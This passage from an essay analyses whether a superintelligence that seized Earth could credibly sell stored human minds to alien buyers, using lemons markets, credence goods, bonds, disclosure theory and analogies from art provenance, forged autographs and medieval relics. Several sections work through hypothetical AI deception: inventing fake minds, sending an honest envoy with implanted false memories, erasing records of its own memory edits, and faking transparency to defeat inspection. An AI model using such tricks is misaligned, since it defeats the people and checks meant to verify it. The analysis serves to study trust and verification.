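Conditional disclosure could reassure a seller that fears theft. The seller might open its files to a buyer whose program was bound to delete them unless the buyer paid. But DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold a secret but can't disclose a false one. A buyer of minds has no guarantee that what the seller discloses is true. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that disclosing source code may be impractical.

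If sellers could prove where their minds came from, a seller who offered no proof would look very suspicious. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite an older result that, under a range of conditions, players who can verifiably disclose their private information behave as if everything were known, because others assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. This can fail when the others don't know whether the silent player had any proof to offer, and an honest seller of minds may well have none.

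### What the buyer would have to read

The buyer would need the seller's entire memory as well as its code. The code might show that the seller was willing to lie, but only the memory could show whether it scanned a particular woman or invented her. Since that memory includes the files for sale, the seller can't reveal all of it without giving away the goods.

The buyer would also need proof that nothing was missing. A seller spread across many stars could leave a few computers off the list, or show one program while running another. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a simpler case in which a sender publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and report only some of the results. If the sender could gain from doing this, and the audience is unsure enough how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender can't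 do as well as one known to run only one experiment. A seller that could have prepared a thousand versions of its memory faces the same problem, even if it shows the true one.

Finally, the buyer has to understand what it reads. Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, although a human brain is far more complex. Marcellino notes that an AI's "source code" is likely to be a neural network, so proving things about its behaviour may take too much computation. In a reply, someone questions whether this would still apply to superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion.

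### Could superintelligences believe each other?

Optimists expect AIs to solve this because the gains from trade would be large. Leskelä suggests that early superintelligences may be as opaque as human brains but could later rebuild themselves in a form that others can check. Several AIs could also build a much more powerful arbitrator to judge whether each was honest, and watch one another during construction so that none could secretly bias it. Others have proposed that two AIs build a new one together, in a place they both monitor, and give it all their resources. Neither would then have to trust the other's account of its goals.

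Sceptics reply that any AI clever enough to prove its honesty is also clever enough to fake the proof. Leskelä argues that an AI might secretly change something in the world before making itself transparent, so that an inspection would find an honest mind while its earlier scheme was still running. A more capable AI may also know of hiding places that the other AI hasn't thought of. An arbitrator powerful enough to detect all this might cost more than the trade is worth.

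The optimists seem to have the better case on promises about the future, because two AIs that build a third together can see what they put into it. But the new AI would know about ancient Earth only what the seller had told it, so the buyer would gain a trustworthy partner without learning whether the minds were real. The arbitrator has a similar weakness. Leskelä expects it to judge honesty partly from an AI's origins and history, and the seller controls nearly all the records of both.

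Evidence from before the takeover would help a little. *Believable Promises* recommends that people film an AI's first start-up at several sites, from published code, and spread the code and videos (or their checksums) so widely that even a fairly superhuman AI would find it hard to alter every copy. If those checksums had left the Solar System before the takeover, a buyer could verify the seller's original code. The buyer still wouldn't know what the seller had done since, or how it had rewritten itself.

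### An honest envoy with false memories

The seller could also get around an inspection by sending an envoy that has itself been deceived. Suppose the seller builds a new AI that never lies, gives it false memories of scanning eight billion people, and sends it to the buyer with a shipload of invented minds. The envoy lets the buyer inspect all its code and memory and sincerely vouches for the goods. Even a perfect test of its honesty would only show that it believes what it says.

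A sincere envoy is weak evidence of an honest seller if a dishonest seller can send one nearly as easily. Suppose all honest sellers and 90% of dishonest ones would send a sincere envoy. A buyer who started out 50% sure that the seller was honest would be only about 53% sure after confirming that the envoy was sincere.

Economists have studied delegates whose incentives differ from those of the people who send them, and Leskelä suggests that an AI could train such a delegate while the other side watches. In a sale of minds, the buyer would see the delegate's memories being copied from the seller's archive, but would still have to find out whether the archive was accurate. The seller could also edit its own memory and destroy every record of the change, so that neither it nor the delegate would know that the minds were invented.

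An honest seller could reduce suspicion of this trick by broadcasting a hash of its whole memory every year from the takeover onwards. A dishonest seller that did the same would have to write its false memories year by year, before it knew who would read them. But from the first year, it could raise its future envoy in a simulated world where the envoy really did scan everyone, and broadcast hashes of the envoy's memory as if they were hashes of its own.

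## What buyers would pay when proof is weak or missing

A buyer that can't tell whether a mind is an original can still make an offer based on how likely it thinks the mind is to be genuine. To estimate that, it has to consider what the seller had reason to do at the takeover. A seller that only wants to profit will preserve people if it expects a distant buyer to pay enough more for originals than for inventions, so the prices buyers are likely to pay help determine whether there are any originals to sell.

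### Why bad goods drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used the example of used cars to show how a market can collapse when only the sellers know what they are selling. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars drop out too.

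In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only the owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to buyers, so they won't buy. At prices above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to buyers, so no car sells at any price. Akerlof counted this lost business as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what buyers lose to cheats.

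The owner of a good car can refuse a low price and keep driving it, but a seller that has already stored eight billion scans gives up almost nothing by selling copies, so it would accept a low price at contact. Low prices instead keep originals off the market earlier, at the takeover, because a seller that foresees them doesn't preserve anyone.

Buyers find out that a car is a lemon when it breaks down, but they may be unable to judge some goods even after buying them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for these. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists use the term in two ways. It can mean a service such as a car repair, where the driver can tell whether the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. It can also mean a product such as tuna caught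 without harming dolphins, which buyers can't tell from other tuna by eating it. A stored mind is like the tuna, because a buyer could be happy with a fake for a million years and never find out.

### A worked example

Suppose an original is worth 100 to the buyer and a fake is worth 2. Preserving a person until the sale costs the seller 10, and inventing one costs 1. These numbers are illustrative, and the real costs may be much smaller relative to the price. The buyer and seller share a gain of 90 from the sale of an original and 1 from the sale of a fake.

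If the buyer has no test, a seller that gets a price P earns P − 10 on an original and P − 1 on a fake, so faking earns 9 more at every price. The buyer can work this out, so it assumes every mind is a fake and offers at most 2, which is too little for any seller to spend 10 on preserving someone.

Even 2 may be too high, because a buyer won't pay more for an invented human than it would spend making one itself. It might pay 2 for the first few, since the seller modelled them on real people and they contain information about humans in general. Once it had studied those, it could probably make its own for about 1, and the seller would earn nothing on the rest.

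### How good a test has to be

Suppose the buyer's test catches a fake with probability d and never rejects an original. A seller that fails the test isn't paid and also loses B, a bond it deposited beforehand. Let c be the preservation cost and k the fabrication cost.

- An honest seller earns P − c.
- A faker earns (1 − d)P − dB − k on average.

A seller earns at least as much from genuine originals as from fakes if d ≥ (c − k)/(P + B), where d is the chance that a fake is caught, c is the cost of supplying an original, k is the cost of supplying a fake, P is the price, and B is the bond lost if the seller is caught. If a fake saves the seller 9, the price is 100 and there is no bond, d must be at least 9%. A test that misses nine out of ten fakes is therefore good enough.

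The seller must pay for preservation whether or not a buyer appears, so if one appears with probability q, c in the formula becomes c/q.

| Chance that a buyer appears | Preservation cost per expected sale | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 19% |
| 1 in 5 | 50 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 99% |

If the chance is below 1 in 10, no test can help, because an honest seller expects to lose money even at a price of 100. Selling copies lowers the threshold, because a seller that expects ten buyers for the same mind preserves the person only once. If each of those buyers runs its own test, the threshold falls to 0.9%.

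A high price can make up for a weak test. To deter fakes, a buyer needs to catch 45% of them at a price of 20, but only 9% at a price of 100. A buyer whose test catches 20% has to pay at least 45. If sellers expect the buyer to haggle the price down to 30, they will make fakes.

The seller doesn't know at the takeover what tests its future customers will have, which helps the buyers. Suppose it thinks that one civilization in ten has recorded enough of Earth to expose any fake, and that the other nine have no test at all. For the seller, d is then 10%, which is enough to make preservation worthwhile. Once it has the originals, it has no reason to invent replacements for the nine, since copying a file is easier than inventing a person. Buyers with no test would then get originals because of what other buyers might know. However, the seller might preserve just enough people to satisfy the well-informed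 buyers and invent the rest.

### Better fakes, false alarms and large orders

Sellers can also spend more on their fakes. Akerlof mentions rice in Indian bazaars to which someone had deliberately added stones of the same colour and shape as the grains. Suppose a crude fake costs 1 and the buyer catches 20% of them, while a careful fake costs 5 and the buyer catches 2%. At a price of 100, the seller earns 79 on average from the crude fake, 90 from an original and 93 from the careful fake. The test deters crude fakes, but the seller offers a careful fake instead. To get originals, the buyer needs a test that meets the threshold for every grade of fake the seller could make.

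Real tests also wrongly reject some originals. If a test rejects a fraction a of them, and the seller loses the payment and the bond each time, then d − a, rather than d, has to reach the threshold. A test that catches 10% of fakes and rejects 5% of originals isn't good enough at a price of 100, because d − a is only 5%.

The buyer can strengthen a weak test by ordering many minds at once and refusing to pay for any of them if the test catches a single fake. In an order of 1,000 minds at 100 each, one fake saves the seller 9 and puts 100,000 at risk. To deter this, the test has to catch only about one fake in 11,000. A seller that fakes the whole order does no better if the test has an independent chance of catching each fake.

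Such a strict rule would be hard on honest sellers. If the test wrongly rejects one original in 10,000, a seller who delivers 1,000 originals has nearly a 10% chance of earning nothing. The rule is also useless if the test never catches a fake.

### The temptation to underpay

So far we have assumed that the price is whatever the seller expected at the takeover, but the two sides settle it at contact. By then the seller has already spent the 10 on preservation and can't get it back. It would accept 3 rather than nothing, so the buyer will be tempted to offer 3. A seller that foresees this won't preserve anyone, even if the buyer has a perfect test. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

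Soares's story of travellers who offer a star for a saved copy of humanity avoids the problem only if AIs can predict, when they take over, that the travellers will pay a star. A civilization could try to make this predictable by broadcasting its prices, but the broadcast would have to reach a planet before its AI took over, and the AI would have to believe it. Competition between buyers wouldn't raise the price much, because the seller can sell copies to all of them and none has to outbid the others.

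### Getting a positive price without proof

Some sellers may have kept originals for reasons unrelated to selling them. For example, Greenblatt thinks an AI would likely have a small motive to keep people alive, which might lead it to store them even if it never expected to meet a buyer. If 10% of the minds on offer are originals, the average mind is worth 11.8 to the buyer (2 + 98 × 0.1). If 30% are, it is worth 31.4.

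But these prices also attract fakers, and a seller without originals can invent as many minds as anyone will buy. A buyer could limit its order to the number of people who might have lived on one planet, but that could still be billions.

Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, model a market in which some sellers dislike lying. They find that such sellers make trade more likely only if goods are traceable in a way that prevents arbitrage. With minds, an honest civilization could buy fakes in good faith and resell them as originals, so the next buyer would gain little by confirming that the seller was honest.

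A price below the cost of inventing a mind deters all fakers. If inventing one costs 1 and the buyer offers 0.9, every mind on offer is an original that somebody had already kept, and the buyer gets something worth 100 for 0.9. But nobody would preserve people to earn 0.9, so this works only if some sellers kept originals for other reasons.

The buyer can offer more if most of the cost of faking comes at the start. Suppose a seller must spend 1,000 to learn to make convincing humans, and then 1 to make each of them. If the buyer takes only ten minds at 100 each, it pays 1,000. A faker would spend 1,010 and lose money, while an honest seller would spend 100 and make a profit of 900. Li, Rocheteau and Weill (2012) derive limits of this sort in *Liquidity and the Threat of Fraudulent Assets* for financial assets that people can counterfeit at a cost. In their model, the threat of fraud caps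 the quantity of each asset that people can trade, and the cap depends on the cost of fraud, the asset's price and how often people trade.

For minds, the weak point is the number of trades, because a seller that expects a hundred such buyers can spread the 1,000 cost of learning to make fakes over a thousand fakes, so each costs only 2. A superintelligence might not need to spend much on learning.

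Repeat sales can also keep a seller honest. Akerlof notes that a brand name lets customers retaliate for disappointing quality by no longer buying. Suppose a seller offers copies of one mind to 100 buyers in turn for 100 each, and each buyer has a 1% chance of exposing a fake. If news of an exposure always arrives before the next sale, a seller of fakes makes about 63 sales on average instead of 100. It loses roughly 3,700 in revenue to save 9.

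News of a fake would usually travel between galaxies too slowly to warn other buyers. If two civilizations meet the seller 300 million light-years from Earth, in opposite directions, a warning from one takes at least 600 million years to reach the other. The seller will have finished both sales by then. The expansion of the universe also leaves the seller with fewer future customers over time, and on its last sale it has no reason to protect its reputation. If no buyer can ever expose a fake, a seller will have a clean record even if it has cheated a hundred times.

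### What a seller's silence shows

Buyers have reason to suspect a seller who could offer proof but stays silent. This idea goes back at least to 1981, when the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked it out. Suppose there are four sellers whose stock is 100%, 70%, 40% and 10% originals, and each can prove its own figure. An average mind from each is worth 100, 70.6, 41.2 and 11.8 to the buyer, respectively.

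1. If all four stay silent, the buyer offers each of them the overall average, 55.9.
2. The best seller can get 100 by proving its figure, so it does.
3. The average for the other three falls to 41.2, so the 70% seller proves its figure too.
4. The average for the last two falls to 26.5, and the 40% seller speaks up.
5. Only the worst seller is left, and the buyer knows what its silence means.

The argument is much weaker if many honest sellers have no proof. Suppose half of all sellers are honest but only 20% of the honest ones have proof. Out of every 100 sellers, 50 dishonest and 40 honest ones would stay silent, so a silent seller would have a 44% chance of being honest. If 90% of honest sellers had proof, the chance would be 9%.

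The buyer can still draw conclusions if a seller failed to do something easy and obviously useful, such as broadcasting a hash of its scans soon after the takeover. The lack of a hash is suspicious, even though having one on record proves little.

### Bonds and late payment

A bond lowers the threshold by giving the seller more to lose. In the worked example, a bond of 100 lowers it from 9% to 4.5%, and a bond of 800 to 1%. The seller has to put the bond where it can't simply take it back, such as in star systems the buyer controls.

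The buyer then has a reason to lie, because if it can keep the bond and also get its money back, it gains 900 by accusing an honest seller, far more than the mind is worth. The two sides could agree to destroy the bond and the payment instead of handing them over, but then the buyer would gain nothing from any accusation, true or false. An AI that the two sides built together could hold the bond and run the agreed test, which would solve enforcement but wouldn't improve the test.

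The buyer could also delay payment until distant witnesses have reported what they saw of Earth. In the earlier example, the buyer is a billion light-years away and the ships travel at 0.8 of light speed, so a report from a witness 200 million light-years beyond the buyer arrives 150 million years after the ships. If the seller values a payment 1% less for every million years of delay, perhaps because galaxies are receding out of its reach, then 100 paid after the wait is worth only about 22 to it at contact, and the detection probability needed rises from 9% to 41%. If the seller discounts by 0.1% per million years instead, the probability needed rises only to about 10.5%.

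Waiting is worthwhile only if the witnesses raise the buyer's chance of catching a fake by more than this. That is unlikely if the seller has made its fakes consistent with Earth's history.

The seller also takes a risk, since the buyer could wake the minds and never pay. The seller could send the files encrypted and keep the key until payment arrived, but then the buyer would wait 150 million years for people it couldn't wake.

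### An experiment with cheating sellers

Dulleck and colleagues tested how people behave in a market for credence goods by having 936 students play 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller could tell which. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 and a serious one 6. The serious treatment fixed either problem, while the minor one fixed only the minor problem. A buyer whose problem was fixed gained 10, minus the price. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6.

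With no safeguards, economic theory predicts no trade. A selfish seller always provides the minor treatment and charges for the serious one. The treatment then works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. A buyer gets 1.6 for staying out and prices were whole numbers, so the buyer will pay at most 3. At that price the seller earns 1, and would also rather stay out.

The table shows what happened when the researchers added one rule at a time, or two in the fourth row. The third column gives the share of possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

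| Rule | Buyers who traded | Gains achieved | Buyers' average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Buyers could recognize sellers they had met before | 63% | 27% | 0.75 |
| Buyers could choose between sellers | 73% | 13% | 1.21 |
| Buyers could recognize and choose sellers | 85% | 14% | 0.94 |
| Sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave | 50% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Sellers had to fix the problem | 82% | 84% | 2.12 |

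The market didn't collapse, partly because 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round even with no safeguards. But buyers earned less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out. Reputation and competition led more people to trade but didn't make trade much more efficient. Buyers did better than staying out only when a rule required sellers to fix the problem.

According to the theory, making sellers charge for what they actually provided should have worked just as well, because sellers could have set prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment, leaving buyers no reason to distrust them. Only about 4% of prices gave equal profits, and about 95% gave sellers a reason to provide too little. Buyers of minds could in principle offer equal-profit prices, say 12 for an original and 3 for a mind openly sold as invented, so that the seller earns 2 on either. But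 a seller could still pass off an invented mind as an original and earn 11.

In some ways, the experiment's conditions favored trade more than a market for minds would. The students saw their earnings after each round, so they knew when a treatment had failed, and they traded less often after being cheated. The buyer of a fake mind wouldn't find out. The game also forced sellers to fix the problem, and two alien civilizations probably have no way to impose a rule like that. The honest sellers were students playing for about 14 euros each, and we can't assume that 27% of misaligned superintelligences would also be honest.

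### What documents add to the price of art

People pay more for art with a documented history. In *In Art We Trust*, Li, Ma and Renneboog (2021) examined 1.8 million lots, mostly paintings and drawings, that auction houses offered between 2007 and 2016. They estimated how much each type of catalogue information added to the price, after allowing for artist, size, subject and other features.

| Information in the catalogue | Added to the price |
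|---|---|
| Mentions in books or scholarly catalogues | 54% |
| Past exhibitions | 42% |
| Past owners | 21% |
| Certificates from the artist, family or experts | 14% |

Some of this is probably not about trust, since museums tend to exhibit better paintings and scholars tend to write about them. But two of the study's other findings suggest that trust matters too. Documents had a larger effect for artists whose work was known to have been forged. After a lawsuit led Christie's to improve its provenance information in 2012, its prices rose by 37% relative to its rival Sotheby's.

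Works of doubtful authorship give a better idea of how buyers price uncertainty. According to Financial Forum's *Investing in Art*, a painting "attributed to" Rubens, which he may or may not have painted, sells for 52% less than an undisputed Rubens, and one from the "school of" Rubens sells for 74% less. If the undisputed Rubens sells for 100, the other two sell for 48 and 26. A buyer who thought the "attributed" painting was either by Rubens or by his school would pay 48 if it had about a 30% chance of being by Rubens. This inference is rough, because doubtful paintings may also be worse paintings, but the prices are what one would expect if buyers pay close to the average value of what they might be getting.

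Buyers would probably discount a doubtful mind more steeply than a doubtful painting. In the worked example, a fake mind is worth 2% of an original, whereas a school piece sells for 26% of the price of a Rubens. Art buyers can also compare a doubtful painting with undisputed ones, draw on specialists who make a living by exposing fakes, and hope that better evidence will turn up later. The seller of a mind controls most of the evidence that could still turn up.

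Antiquities seem even closer to stored minds, because many have no record of who dug them up. Stoll, a lawyer who studied the antiquities market, found that objects with a recorded ownership history carry less risk and sell for more. In *Market Responses to Court Rulings*, Beltrametti and Marrone (2016) examined 20 years of auctions. After courts punished people for dealing in illicit antiquities, the share of objects with a documented history rose, and so did the premium buyers paid for them.

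But a documented history mainly protects the buyer of an antiquity from losing it in court. A looted Greek vase with no paperwork is still genuine because, in the terms used for minds, it has an unbroken causal link to ancient Greece. The premium for documentation also depends on courts that can punish dealers, and a buyer of minds has no such court.

### Forged autographs

Akerlof expected merchants to make a living by identifying and guaranteeing good products where quality is hard to judge. A merchant could earn up to the difference between what a buyer would pay and what a seller would accept. That difference is 90 in the worked example, so a civilization that had watched Earth could profit by certifying minds. But a faker could afford to pay that civilization up to 99 for a false certificate.

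The trade in sports autographs shows how this can go wrong. In the late 1990s the FBI ran an undercover investigation, Operation Bullpen, into a ring of forgers in southern California. The FBI estimated that more than half of the autographs on sale from the most sought-after athletes and celebrities were forged, and that forged memorabilia brought in over $100 million a year. Agents found baseballs with Mother Teresa's signature, and the forgeries came with certificates of authenticity.

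In the worked example, the average mind would still be worth 51 to the buyer if half of those on offer were fakes. The autograph market likewise survived a very high rate of fraud, probably because most customers never found out and enjoyed owning the balls they had bought.

Major League Baseball responded in 2001 by sending independent authenticators, many of them current or former police officers, to watch players sign and attach a numbered hologram to each item. This works well because the witness sees the autograph being signed, and a player can always sign another ball. The FBI could also send in undercover agents and arrest the forgers. But nobody can repeat the scan of a person who died hundreds of millions of years ago, and any witness to the seller's original scan would have been in the seller's power.

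### The medieval trade in relics

Medieval Christians bought and sold the bodies and body parts of saints, often centuries after the saints' deaths and usually with no way to check whose bones they were. Prices could still be enormous. In 1239 King Louis IX of France acquired what he believed was Christ's crown of thorns from the emperor of Constantinople, who had pawned it to a Venetian. The price is usually given as 135,000 livres, more than three times what Louis spent on the Sainte-Chapelle, the chapel he built to house it.

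In the twelfth century the abbot Guibert of Nogent complained that two churches claimed to have the head of John the Baptist. Comparing sellers' offers is about the only test here that a buyer of minds could copy, and it catches only careless fakes. A second head of John the Baptist shows that at least one is false, but a second file of the same woman may just be another copy. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council banned the sale of relics and required the pope's approval before anyone could venerate a new one. The Church could try to enforce these rules because it had authority over most of the buyers.

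The relic trade is only limited evidence that originals can fetch very high prices for centuries with almost no proof, because many buyers wanted a relic for what it would do, such as heal the sick or attract pilgrims. A false relic could attract just as many pilgrims as a real one if people believed in it, so a church could profit from either. The church also had good reason not to look too closely at bones it had already paid for. An alien collector who plans to exhibit or resell human minds would be in much the same position, and might pay well for a mind that other aliens will accept as an original. A rescuer who wants to help people who really lived on Earth would gain nothing from others believing that a mind is original.
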